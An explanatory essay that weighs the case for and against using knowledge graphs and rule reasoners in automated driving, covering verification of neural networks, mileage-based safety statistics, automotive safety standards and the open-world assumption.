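# Why knowledge graphs are proposed for automated driving: the case from verifiability and explainability, and the case against

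## What is a knowledge graph, and where would it sit in a self-driving car?

A knowledge graph stores facts as named relations between entities, with a schema that defines what the entities and relations mean. *Knowledge Graphs* (Hogan, Blomqvist and colleagues, 2020) traces the phrase back to at least 1972, but it became common only after Google announced its Knowledge Graph in 2012. Banks, shops and search engines now use such graphs to combine data from many sources. Some researchers and suppliers want to put one in automated cars. Neural networks do most of the perception and much of the planning in those cars, and nobody can simply read off what a network has learned. A graph holds facts and rules that an engineer can read and a program can reason over, and proponents hope this would make driving decisions easier to check and explain.

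### The driving task

Engineers usually divide driving into stages. Perception turns data from cameras, radar and lidar (a laser rangefinder) into a list of objects with positions and speeds, and finds the area where the car can drive. Scene understanding works out how the objects relate to one another and to the road, such as which lane a cyclist is in and which traffic light applies to which lane. Prediction forecasts the paths of other road users over the next several seconds. Planning chooses a path for the car, and control turns that path into steering, throttle and brake commands. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) describes much the same pipeline, but without scene understanding as a stage. *A Survey on Knowledge Graph-based Methods for Automated Driving* (Luettin, Monka and colleagues, 2022) lists scene understanding as a separate component. A graph fits most naturally there,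 because that stage's output already consists of objects and relations.

A modular system keeps these stages as separate programs that pass defined data to one another, so engineers can debug or replace one stage without touching the rest. But Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out that a perception module may score well on detection measures that have little to do with planning, and that the planner may receive a late, simplified summary that lacks some of the information the sensors captured. To avoid these problems, engineers train an end-to-end system as a whole to turn sensor data into a planned path. Early versions went straight from camera image to steering angle. Many current ones compute object lists, bird's-eye maps or forecasts on the way, but Guan and colleagues still count them as end-to-end because training shapes all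 of these around the final plan.

So the companies' systems differ less than the labels suggest. Wayve trains one network for the whole driving task, and Tesla scrapped its modular code for an end-to-end design. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, conceded that the modular approach had been much easier to debug, but said that "codifying human values was really difficult". That is an objection to writing driving knowledge down as rules, from a company that had worked with an explicit design. Waymo also trains its model end to end, but its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a model that also outputs objects, their attributes and elements of the road layout, which the company uses for safety checks while the car drives. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from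 Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate onboard layer then tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic laws. Waymo describes that layer as AI-based and mentions no knowledge graph in it.

In a self-driving car, a knowledge graph could hold the scene description that perception passes to planning, or check each path the planner proposes. Engineers could also use it in the laboratory to search recorded drives or generate test cases, or convert it into numbers and feed it to a neural network. The first two uses require a component that identifies objects. A network that maps pixels directly to steering doesn't output objects, so the graph would need a separate perception system. The graph would then describe what that system detected, which may not be what the steering was based on.

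### Triples, ontologies, rules and reasoners

A knowledge graph stores each fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (bus, isIn, lane 2). The subjects and objects are the graph's nodes, and the relations are arrows between them. RDF, a standard format for such data on the web, uses this model. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Primer* (2026) attributes much of RDF's usefulness to the fact that an entity can be the object of one triple and the subject of another, which lets a program follow connections from fact to fact.

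An ontology is the schema of the graph: its classes, its relations and the logical constraints on them. One constraint might be that every school bus is a bus, and another that anything showing flashing red lights is a vehicle. If a camera system mistakenly writes that a tree shows flashing red lights, a program following the semantics that Hogan and colleagues set out derives that the tree is a vehicle. A programmer would expect it to reject the triple instead. A contradiction appears only if the ontology also includes the constraint that nothing is both a tree and a vehicle.

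A rule has an IF part and a THEN part, each a pattern of triples with variables. A reasoner is a program that derives new facts from the stored facts, the ontology and the rules. In the most direct method, the reasoner finds every way of filling in the variables that makes the IF part match the graph, adds the corresponding THEN part as a new triple, and repeats until a full pass adds nothing. The list of facts and rules used to derive a conclusion is called its derivation trace.

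Reasoners are attractive because their answers come with a guarantee. In *Ask Ian*, an interview on the website of the reasoner company he co-founded, Ian Horrocks explains that any answer such a system gives is correct, and that it will always find a correct answer if one exists. But for the full set of features in OWL, the most widely used ontology language, no algorithm can always decide whether one graph follows from another, as Hogan and colleagues note. Designers therefore restrict what the ontology can express, or accept that the reasoner will miss some conclusions. "Correct" also means only that the answer follows from the facts and rules the reasoner was given. If a traffic light has been wrongly identified, the reasoner will derive the wrong duty even if every step of its reasoning is valid.

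The definition of "knowledge graph" is contested. Hogan and colleagues adopt an inclusive one, a graph of data meant to accumulate and convey knowledge of the real world, with or without a schema. A scene graph, which records the objects in one traffic scene and the relations between them, would then usually count, even without a formal ontology. This matters when judging claims of success for knowledge graphs, because a result from a scene graph without an ontology is evidence that explicit relations help but much weaker evidence about formal reasoning.

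### A stopped school bus

A car approaches a school bus that has stopped on an undivided road with its red lights flashing. Eight triples are enough to describe the situation.

| No. | Triple | Origin of the fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (car, approaches, bus) | object tracking |
| 2 | (bus, type, SchoolBus) | camera |
| 3 | (bus, hasMotion, stopped) | object tracking |
| 4 | (bus, shows, flashingRedLights) | camera |
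| 5 | (car, isOn, road) | positioning and map |
| 6 | (bus, isOn, road) | object tracking and map |
| 7 | (road, type, SingleCarriageway) | map |
| 8 | (SingleCarriageway, subClassOf, UndividedRoad) | ontology |

Triple 8 is there because the map and the traffic rule use different words for the same sort of road, a common situation when the data come from different suppliers. The rule has seven conditions, with v, b and r as variables:

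IF (v, approaches, b) and (b, type, SchoolBus) and (b, hasMotion, stopped) and (b, shows, flashingRedLights) and (v, isOn, r) and (b, isOn, r) and (r, type, UndividedRoad), THEN (v, mustStopFor, b).

This rule is an illustration, not the text of any statute. A real rule would need to give at least a stopping distance and say when the car may move again.

1. Triples 7 and 8 match the general rule for subclasses: whatever belongs to a class also belongs to any class that contains it. The reasoner adds triple 9, (road, type, UndividedRoad).
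2. With v = car, b = bus and r = road, triples 1 to 6 and triple 9 satisfy all seven conditions. The reasoner adds triple 10, (car, mustStopFor, bus).
3. A further pass adds nothing, and the reasoner stops.

An engineer can find out why the car had to stop by reading the whole trace of eight triples and two rules. If the duty to stop was wrong, one of those ten items was wrong, and the engineer can usually find out which.

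Suppose that low sun hides the lights from the camera, so triple 4 never enters the graph. The reasoner no longer derives a duty to stop. It does not derive permission to pass either, because OWL and similar languages adopt the open-world assumption, under which a fact missing from the graph is unknown, not false. The rule above does not cover what the planner should do when the state of the lights is unknown, so somebody must decide. Even when the reasoner correctly derives the duty to stop, triple 10 only records it. A planner that never consults the graph, or gives it little weight, can still drive past the bus.

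### The same graph as numbers

Engineers can also turn the graph into input for a neural network. An embedding assigns each entity and relation a vector, typically a list of fifty to a thousand numbers, and a formula uses three vectors to compute how plausible a triple is. Training adjusts the vectors until triples in the graph score high and altered ones score low. The formula can then rank facts that the graph lacks. In *Knowledge-infused learning for autonomous driving*, a Bosch slide presentation, Henson (2021) gives the example of estimating the probability that a child is nearby, given the rest of the scene. A graph neural network takes its connections from the graph. In each layer, every node combines numbers from its neighbours, and training fits the combination to a task such as classifying the driving situation.

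Converting the graph to vectors loses its logic. No single number in a vector corresponds to the school-bus rule, and some scoring formulas cannot make even basic distinctions. DistMult, a well-known one, always gives (car, follows, truck) and (truck, follows, car) the same score. *From Knowledge Graph Embedding to Ontology Embedding?* (Gutiérrez-Basulto and Schockaert, 2018) showed that some of the most popular embedding methods cannot model even very simple types of rule. It also showed that embeddings that represent relations as convex regions can capture one class of rules exactly, so the loss is not inevitable.

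The same question arises for graph neural networks, where it can be tested precisely. A rule is sound for a network if, on every possible set of facts, the network predicts everything that the rule derives. *Relational Graph Convolutional Networks Do Not Learn Sound Rules* (Morris, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments in which a popular type of graph network was trained to fill in missing facts on standard benchmarks. The networks often reached high to near-perfect accuracy, yet the researchers verified that no rule in Datalog, a simple language of IF-THEN rules like the one about the bus, was sound for them. This happens because negative weights allow an added fact to lower a score. Such a network might predict the duty to stop in every test scene, then fail to predict it when a parked van is added to the facts. Forcing small weights to zero during training produced more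 sound rules but lowered accuracy.

Morris and Horrocks (2025), in *Sound Logical Explanations for Mean Aggregation Graph Neural Networks*, got better results with a related type of network. They barred negative weights, achieved comparable or better performance on standard benchmarks, and extracted sound rules, though some of the rules were nonsensical. None of these experiments concerned driving, but they show that including a knowledge graph in a system does not guarantee that its decisions follow human-readable rules.

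### The proposal as an argument

Luettin and colleagues name verifiability, explainability and safety among the questions that automated driving has left unanswered. They describe the drawbacks of deep learning and argue that knowledge graphs are "well suited to address all of these drawbacks". Their reasoning is spread over an introduction and a conclusion. Put in order, it looks like this:

1. Automated cars must meet the safety standard ISO 26262, which requires engineers to specify the behaviour of components fully and to verify each refinement against its specification.
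2. Deep-learning systems do not give engineers enough information to understand what the network has learned, so they are hard to interpret and validate.
3. Deep-learning systems tend to make unpredictable and critical errors when conditions differ from the training data.
4. Traffic laws and typical driver behaviour govern driving, and traditional deep learning cannot easily take in such explicit knowledge.
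5. Knowledge graphs can represent complex relations between entities, and can combine rules, common sense and other kinds of knowledge in one structure.
6. Therefore, knowledge graphs are well suited to remedy the drawbacks in 2, 3 and 4, and will play an important part in making automated driving safer and feasible.

The conclusion does not follow from the premises as they stand. Premise 5 concerns what a graph can contain, and the conclusion concerns how a car would perform with one on board. To get from one to the other the argument needs a further premise:

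(B) When a driving system uses knowledge in this form, engineers can verify more of its decisions, its explanations give the real causes of what it did, and it drives more safely in situations its training data did not cover.

Nearly everything in dispute is in B, and some of its three parts could easily be true while others are false. A graph might make a decision easier to verify without making the car safer on an unfamiliar road. Luettin and colleagues support B mainly by analogy with the benefits that graphs have brought in other domains. The analogy gives some support, but a wrong fact is easier to tolerate in web search or shopping than in a car beside a school bus.

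"Using a knowledge graph" can mean reasoning with its explicit facts and rules or learning vectors from it. Explicit facts and rules help with the problem in premise 2, that people cannot read what a network has learned. But much of the recent progress that Luettin and colleagues cite is in embeddings and graph neural networks, which are again lists of learned numbers. These may well help with premise 3, but they are not readable in the way the original graph is. Good results from them are therefore little evidence of verifiability, and a clear derivation trace is little evidence that a system will be accurate in strange conditions.

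The 2022 survey by Luettin and colleagues lists rules for uncontrolled intersections and narrow roads, right-of-way reasoning, and the prediction of objects missing from a scene, but it found "only very few" graph-based approaches for any component or task. Luettin and colleagues took this as a sign of much potential for research. It could equally mean that engineers had considered the idea and preferred something else. *From Scene Graphs to Answers* (2026) presents a system that uses a scene graph to answer questions about traffic scenes. A symbolic solver handles the unambiguous questions and passes the rest to a language model. This combination improved the answers with both of the language models tested. However, learned perception and tests with incomplete or noisy graphs are left to future work, and the system was not used to drive a car.

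### Who makes the case

Four researchers at Bosch, which supplies parts and software to carmakers, wrote the 2022 survey, and several of the methods it reviews are their own. One of them, Cory Henson, presented an earlier version of the case in slides from 2021. Henson lists explainability, consistency and obedience to traffic law among the opportunities, and adds that background knowledge could make up for the lack of data on many open-road situations, which have few relevant examples.

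The most recent public advocate is Horrocks, an Oxford computer science professor and company founder. In June 2026 he argued in TechRadar's *Self-driving cars aren’t the challenge* that the industry's real difficulty is now proving that the car's decisions are safe and lawful, rather than getting it to drive. His proposal is narrower than Bosch's. Machine learning still handles perception, and a "supervisory reasoning layer" checks the car's behaviour against explicit rules in real time. Manufacturers could then adapt a car to another country by changing the rules instead of retraining the whole system. This version relies less on premise B, because its supporters have to show only that the graph catches bad decisions and documents good ones, not that it improves the driving itself.

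It depends all the more on perception. Horrocks mentions reports of an automated car that entered a taped-off crime scene in Harlesden, London, to illustrate the challenge. A rule about police cordons would have helped if the car had detected the tape and planned to drive through anyway, but if the car never detected the tape, the rule would have had no triple to match. The article does not specify which happened.

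Horrocks also has a commercial stake. He co-founded Oxford Semantic Technologies, which sells a reasoner called RDFox and which Samsung acquired in 2024. In May, the month before the article appeared, Tarre (2026) reported in *Ignite & Oxford launch AI tool for AV safety compliance* that RDFox would power a product for checking automated cars against traffic law. The article's byline discloses the company, but the article names neither RDFox nor the product. The company's marketing makes stronger claims than Horrocks does. Oxford Semantic Technologies' *Autonomous Vehicles* says RDFox "guarantees truth, accuracy, and auditability", but a reasoner can guarantee only that its conclusions follow from what it received. None of this refutes the argument. Horrocks also co-wrote the 2024 and 2025 studies of graph neural networks, which are careful mathematical work, though their findings about unreadable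 networks suit a company that sells explicit rules.

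## Why is a deep-learning driving system hard to verify?

To verify a driving system, engineers have to show that it meets its requirements. They could write the requirements down in full and check the design against them, prove mathematically that the network has some property, or drive the car far enough to measure how often it fails. Deep learning makes each of these difficult for a different reason, and a knowledge graph would help with some of these difficulties much more than with others.

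### Nobody can write down what a pedestrian looks like

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means preventing harm from malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. It arranges development in the shape of a V. Engineers work down the left side, turning a hazard into a safety requirement for the whole vehicle, then requirements for each component, then a design and code. They work up the right side by testing each result against the requirement it came from. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017) explains that the left side depends on a full specification, which a learned component doesn't have.

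One requirement is that the car must not hit pedestrians. Engineers can refine this into a requirement to brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path, and then into one that the detector must report every pedestrian within, say, 60 metres. The next refinement would have to state which images contain a pedestrian. A colour image of 1920 by 1080 pixels is a list of about 6.2 million numbers. Nobody knows how to write a condition on those numbers that holds for a child in a raincoat and for a man half hidden by a van, but not for a poster of either.

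Engineers supply examples instead of a written specification, and training fits the network to them. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) warns against treating training as verification, because it makes the network "correct by construction" only with respect to the training set, and even there only as far as the model and the learning algorithm allow. For any other image, engineers have no written requirement to check the network's answer against.

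*An Analysis of ISO 26262* offers partial remedies. Engineers can set detailed requirements for the training and test data. They can write down parts of the missing specification, such as that pedestrians are less than nine feet tall, and use a filter to discard any detection of a taller pedestrian. They can run two recognisers with different models and training sets, and treat disagreement as a sign of failure. For functions that engineers can specify fully, the standard could require conventional programming.

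Knowledge graphs fit that suggestion about conventional programming quite well. Engineers can write down the duty to stop for a school bus with flashing lights, at least roughly, so they don't have to leave it to a network. But a graph doesn't help with recognising the bus or the lights, because engineers can't write down how to do that.

### What a tool can prove about a network

Even without a full specification, engineers can state a narrower property and try to prove it. A verification tool takes a network, a region of possible inputs and a property that the outputs should have. It searches the region for an input whose output breaks the property, and it either finds such a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time. For image networks a common property is local robustness. A network is robust at an image x if it gives the same label to every image x′ that satisfies

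|x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel value i,

where ε is a small number. That region contains far too many images to try one by one, so a proof covers cases that no test programme could.

The difficulty comes from the network's units. Many networks use rectified linear units, or ReLUs, each of which computes a weighted sum z of its inputs and outputs max(0, z). This function is linear on either side of zero, and computers handle linear problems well. But a verification tool may have to consider both sides for every unit, and n units give up to 2ⁿ combinations, which is about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units.

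Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, proved that the problem is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is quick, because one only has to run the network on it. Finding one can be as hard as 3-SAT, a classic problem about logical formulas. Such a formula is a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of three true-or-false conditions to hold, and the question is whether any assignment of true and false satisfies all the clauses at once. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU is enough to evaluate a clause:

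y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

The value of y is 0 when all three conditions are 0, and 1 when at least one of them is 1. A final layer adds up the y values of all the clauses, and further units force the inputs to stay very close to 0 or 1. The network can then output almost exactly the number of clauses if and only if the formula has a solution. A tool that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on 3-SAT, and through it on many other hard problems.

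NP-completeness concerns the worst case, and verification tools are often much faster. Katz and colleagues tested their tool on 45 prototype networks for keeping aircraft apart, each with 300 ReLUs and five inputs. They proved, for example, that the advice "clear of conflict" never appears when another aircraft is close enough and on a collision course. One of their robustness proofs took four hours. Nine years later, three tools settled all 186 properties in a contest benchmark built on the same family of networks, within a limit of about two minutes each.

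*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of that contest. The table gives some of the results for α,β-CROWN, the tool that won overall. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts.

| Network | Parameters | Property | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Correct advice over a range of flight situations | 139 | 47 | 0 |
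| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Same label after small changes to all pixels | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | Same label after changes to one, some or all pixels | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Same label after tiny changes to all pixels | 123 | 0 | 77 |

As the VGG16 row shows, a tool can prove properties of a large network if the region is small enough, because most units then stay on one side of zero and the tool has few cases to split. The traffic-sign networks are about a hundred times smaller, yet no tool proved a single property of them. This was mostly because the properties were false. For 36 of the 45, the winner found an altered image that changes the label, although the most accurate of the three networks recognises 96% of German test signs. For a cut-down version of the YOLO object detector, also in the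 contest, the winner proved in 66 of 72 cases that the detector would still find an object after small changes to the picture.

The contest's transformers are the networks most similar to current driving models, many of which use the same architecture. They have two or three layers and classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 of their properties, compared with 123 for the contest's winner. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with known counterexamples, so the results were unlikely to reveal when a tool wrongly reported a proof. ACT also gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest. Driving models are far larger than these transformers. NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1, an open driving model released in January 2026, has about 10 billion parameters, more than 100,000 times as many.

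That gap may narrow. A two-person team built the contest's runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with an AI coding agent, and it settled nearly as many properties as the winner.

I would expect more lasting trouble with the properties themselves.

To prove that a car always yields to pedestrians, a tool would need an input region containing every image of a pedestrian about to cross, and nobody can define that region in pixels. One contest benchmark avoids this problem by adding a second network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. The tool then checks whether the distance estimated from the image matches the chosen one. The winning tool proved 8 of the 21 properties and refuted 12, but such a proof covers only the images that the generator can produce. The aircraft networks don't have this problem because their inputs are quantities such as speed and course, which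 engineers can use directly to state a rule. A planner that works from a list of objects has the same advantage, but any proof about it assumes the list is correct.

### How many miles are enough?

Suppose that a car has the same unknown probability p of a fatal failure in every mile, and that the miles are independent. The probability of driving n miles without a death is then (1 − p)ⁿ. If a fleet has in fact driven n miles without a death, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which so clean a record would have had only a 5% chance:

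(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

p ≈ 3/n

The last step uses the fact that ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing 3 by 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ gives a requirement of about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. A single death raises the limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, and the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. At the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, 3.9 million miles without an injury are enough.

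All this shows only that the car is no worse than human drivers. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would need to drive about 11 billion miles to show that its fatality rate is 20% lower, with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that estimates in the billions rely on a Gaussian approximation, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. The objection doesn't apply to the 275 million figure, which comes from the exact formula. It does little to weaken the larger estimates, because even 5 billion miles, Kalra and Paddock's estimate without the 80% condition, would involve about 43 deaths, enough for the approximation to be reasonable.

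Waymo has now passed 200 million driverless miles, so the distances no longer look impossible. The assumption that p stays the same is harder to satisfy, because a software update gives the car a new p. With conventional code, engineers can sometimes show that a change affects only one function, but retraining can alter any weight in a network and therefore its response to any scene. Miles driven before the update count only to the extent that engineers can show that the new version behaves like the old one, for instance by replaying recorded drives.

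Moving to a new city raises a similar problem. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Thomas (2016) points out that the comparison with human drivers holds only "under the same range and frequency of conditions". A fleet could build up a perfect record in a city without snow, but that record could not reveal how safely it drives in snow. If the fleet then moves to a city where 5% of its miles are snowy, and its death rate in snow is a hundred times the human average, its overall rate will be five times the human average even if it never kills anyone on a dry road.

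Engineers call such a change in the inputs "distribution shift". The designers of the traffic-sign networks in the verification contest measured its effect by training the networks on German signs and then testing them on Belgian and Chinese signs, using only the classes that also occur in the German set. The most accurate network scored 96% on German signs, 88% on Belgian signs and 82% on Chinese signs, so its error rate was about five times as high on Chinese signs as on German ones. These are small networks with weights restricted to plus or minus one, so the size of the drop can't be applied to a modern car, but the results show that a network that scores well in one country may do much worse in another.

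*Knowledge Augmented Machine Learning with Applications in Autonomous Driving* (Wörmann, Bogdoll and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of distribution shift in pedestrian detection. Specialised pedestrian detectors generalised poorly to datasets they weren't trained on, and a general-purpose detector trained carefully on larger and more varied data could beat them. Wörmann and colleagues favour adding explicit knowledge to networks, but the remedy in this study was better data. They also note that real recordings can hardly supply enough scenes in which the car is about to hit someone, and suggest simulating more. Distribution shift is therefore a good reason to distrust a driving network's test scores, but not yet a reason to prefer a knowledge graph over other remedies.

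### From full specification to a safety case

Luettin and colleagues overstated the requirement in 2022 when they described adherence to ISO 26262, including full specification, as a prerequisite for automated driving. Other standards had already begun to call for a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The argument has to address gaps in the specification, but engineers can make it without first closing every gap.

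ISO 26262 still applies to the electronics and conventional software around a network. It has no special methods for machine learning, so engineers who follow it alone still face the whole specification problem. According to *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025), a development team should first decide which parts of a system remain under ISO 26262 and which need the adapted process in ISO/PAS 8800.

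ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers harm that occurs without a malfunction. A camera system that misses a pedestrian against a low sun, for example, may be working exactly as its engineers built it. Under the standard, engineers must look for the conditions that trigger such failures, test the hazardous scenarios they know about, and argue that the risk from unknown ones is acceptably low. They can find and limit a learned detector's weaknesses this way without a complete definition of a pedestrian.

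UL 4600 is a 2020 American standard for vehicles that drive without human supervision. Its central requirement is a safety case, an argument that the vehicle is safe. It sets no pass mark or minimum mileage. Developers have to justify their training and test data for the operational design domain, the roads and conditions in which the car is meant to drive. They must also keep checking the safety case against what happens on the road, and have an independent assessor review it.

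ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, was written specifically for artificial intelligence in road vehicles and complements the two other ISO documents. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), engineers should derive the safety requirements from sources that include the functions and safety requirements assigned to the AI system, a definition of its input space, desired safety properties, safety analyses, and weaknesses found in operation. The requirements can therefore grow as engineers learn how the network fails. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) lists evidence that a safety case for a learned component needs, such as data quality assessments, robustness evaluations, and performance figures under varied conditions. Separate standards cover some of this evidence, including an ISO/IEC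 series on data quality listed in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (2025).

The specification problem remains under this approach. Engineers no longer have to define a pedestrian in pixels, but they do have to justify a numerical target for the detector. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) observes that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already turned the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into measurable targets for the AI component. The paper argues that nobody has done this for cars that drive themselves in some conditions but may ask a human to take over. To get from one death per 100 million miles to the share of pedestrians that a detector may miss at 40 metres, engineers would need to know how often people step into the road, how often the radar catches what the camera misses, and whether a miss in one frame makes a miss in the next more likely.

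Engineers can also design the driving system to handle the network's failures. *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a runtime monitor, a program that checks the system's behaviour against formal specifications while the system runs and triggers a safe state when it detects a violation. Under ISO 26262, the monitor would count as a safety mechanism, and engineers could verify it even if they couldn't verify the network. However, the monitor catches only failures that its specifications describe and that it can detect from its inputs.

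Luettin and colleagues' premise about ISO 26262 therefore needs rewording to say that engineers must argue, with evidence, that the remaining risk is acceptable. This version favors knowledge graphs less. Rules that engineers can specify completely would still be strong evidence for the part of the system that applies them, but engineers would have to justify in the safety case why they chose a graph over more varied data, a second detector, or a monitor that uses no graph.

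## What does a knowledge graph let engineers prove?

A reasoner can back each of its conclusions with a proof, which engineers could use as evidence in a safety case. Let K be the stored facts, ontology and rules that the reasoner works from. A statement α follows from K, written K ⊨ α, if α is true in every possible situation where all of K is true. A reasoner is sound if it derives only statements that follow from K.

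The school-bus reasoner is sound. Suppose that the eight original triples and both rules are true, but that the reasoner adds a false triple. When it added the first false triple, every triple that matched the rule's IF part was true, because no false triple had entered the graph before. The rule was true too, so its THEN part must be true, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument covers any scene, however strange, and any number of rules. As long as the facts and rules are true, engineers can therefore verify the reasoner once instead of measuring its failures over many miles of driving.

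### How a valid proof can mislead

Two of the eight triples come from the camera alone: that the vehicle is a school bus, and that its red lights are flashing. Suppose that the first report is right 98% of the time and the second 95% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) If the errors are independent and everything else is certain, both reports are true in

0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931

of cases, so about 7% of the proofs of a duty to stop rest on a false premise. Without independence the figure lies between 93%, when the two errors never coincide, and 95%, when they coincide as often as possible. With ten perceived facts, each 99% reliable and independent, all ten would be true only 90% of the time.

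Those figures concern false reports, which make the car stop unnecessarily. Missed facts are more dangerous. If the camera fails to detect a school bus's flashing lights, the reasoner produces no proof, so engineers have nothing to inspect.

The rules and the ontology can be wrong too. Suppose somebody merging two suppliers' maps enters (DualCarriageway, subClassOf, UndividedRoad) by mistake. The car will stop for a school bus on the far side of a central barrier, and every step of the trace will be valid. An engineer could follow the trace to the bad triple, but somebody has to suspect a mistake first.

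### Checking the rules against one another

Engineers can find some mistakes without any scene at all. Suppose they add a rule about police officers to the school-bus rule:

IF (v, approaches, b) and (p, type, PoliceOfficer) and (p, wavesOn, v), THEN (v, mustPass, b).

They also add a constraint to the ontology that no vehicle can have both a duty to stop for something and a duty to pass it. To check whether the two rules can clash, they invent a car, a bus, a road and an officer, enter only the facts needed to satisfy both IF parts, and run the reasoner. It derives both duties and reports a contradiction. One invented scene is enough because any real scene in which both rules apply to the same car and bus contains the same pattern of facts. If the invented facts had contradicted the ontology before either rule applied, the rules could never clash in a situation that the ontology allows.

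The same method finds rules that can never apply. If a rule requires a road to be both a motorway and undivided, and the ontology excludes such roads, the reasoner will show that nothing can satisfy the IF part. An engineer who thought the rule covered a hazard then knows that it doesn't.

Conflicts between numerical requirements are harder to detect. For example, a requirement never to brake harder than 3 m/s² conflicts with a requirement to stop within 25 metres from 50 km/h, because stopping from that speed at 3 m/s² takes about 32 metres. Ordinary ontology reasoning doesn't include this sort of calculation. *Using Ontologies for the Formalization and Recognition of Criticality for Automated Driving* (Westhofen, Neurohr et al., 2022) instead computes distances, paths and blocked views in ordinary Python code and passes the results to the reasoner as facts. This works for a recorded scene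 because the recording provides the positions needed for the calculations. According to the paper, checking rules in the abstract would require a logic that can represent space and time, which OWL's logic can't fully do.

Westhofen and colleagues designed their urban traffic ontology, A.U.T.O., with several such checks in mind. Engineers could check whether a foggy night and sun glare can occur together, whether left and right turns cover every possible manoeuvre (they don't, because a car can also drive straight on), and whether a pedestrian moving at 40 km/h is consistent with the ontology's constraints on pedestrians. The last check could even catch some perception errors, if the ontology includes a pedestrian's top speed. These checks depend less on perception than anything else engineers can do with a graph, and they are among the best reasons to build one. But Westhofen and colleagues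 only defined the checks and left their practical evaluation to future work.

### Why silence proves nothing

Engineers could resolve the clash by making the school-bus rule apply unless an officer is waving the car on, but the reasoner would then have to establish that no officer is doing so before applying the rule. Under the open-world assumption, a missing triple doesn't establish this (K ⊭ α doesn't imply K ⊨ ¬α). In *Temporalizing Ontology-Based Data Access*, Baader, Borgwardt and Lippmann give this as one of the ways in which querying through an ontology differs from querying an ordinary database, which treats its facts as complete.

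This caution is often right for a car. Westhofen and colleagues give the example of a person in a carnival costume whose odd shape the detector fails to recognise. The graph then contains no traffic participant, but the reasoner doesn't conclude that the road is empty. The assumption also applies over time. *Answering Temporal Conjunctive Queries over Description Logic Ontologies for Situation Recognition* (Westhofen, Neurohr and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two moments. At the first, a person is driving a vehicle, and in the ontology no driver is a pedestrian. There are no data for the second. A reasoner can prove that the person was not a pedestrian at some moment, but not that the person was never one, because the driver may have got out by the second moment.

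Logic programs usually adopt the closed-world assumption instead, under which anything the program can't derive is false. This allows rules with exceptions, and it allows a rule such as:

IF (v, approaches, b) and NOT (v, mustStopFor, b), THEN (v, mayPass, b).

When low sun hides the flashing lights, the program can't derive the duty to stop, so it derives permission to pass. That permission is wrong, even though the program derived it correctly under its own convention. If the lights become visible a second later, the program withdraws the permission. An OWL reasoner never has to withdraw a conclusion because of a new fact, since anything that follows from a set of facts still follows when more facts are added.

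So a closed-world program may give the planner a false answer, and an open-world reasoner may give no answer. One remedy is to supply evidence of absence. If lidar measures a stretch of road as empty, perception can record that as a fact, and the ontology can state that an empty stretch contains no pedestrian. The reasoner can then prove that nobody is there, though the proof is only as reliable as the lidar measurement. Another remedy is a more cautious rule, such as the requirement cited by Westhofen and colleagues that a car adapt its speed wherever "the absence of pedestrians is not guaranteed". On a street lined with parked vans, their absence is almost never guaranteed, so engineers still have to decide how slowly the car should drive.

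### Four ways to connect the graph to the car

How much of the guarantee reaches the road depends on what the driving system does with the reasoner's conclusions.

| What the graph does | What the proof covers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Advises the network | The advice follows from the facts and rules | Whether the plan reflects the advice |
| Vetoes plans | A plan that passes obeys the rules, given the facts in the graph | Wrong or missing facts, and what to do when no plan passes |
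| Monitors and logs | Each logged violation is one, given the recorded facts | Prevention, and violations hidden by missing facts |
| Supports work before deployment | The rules are consistent, and certain recorded or simulated drives break or obey them | What the car does in other situations |

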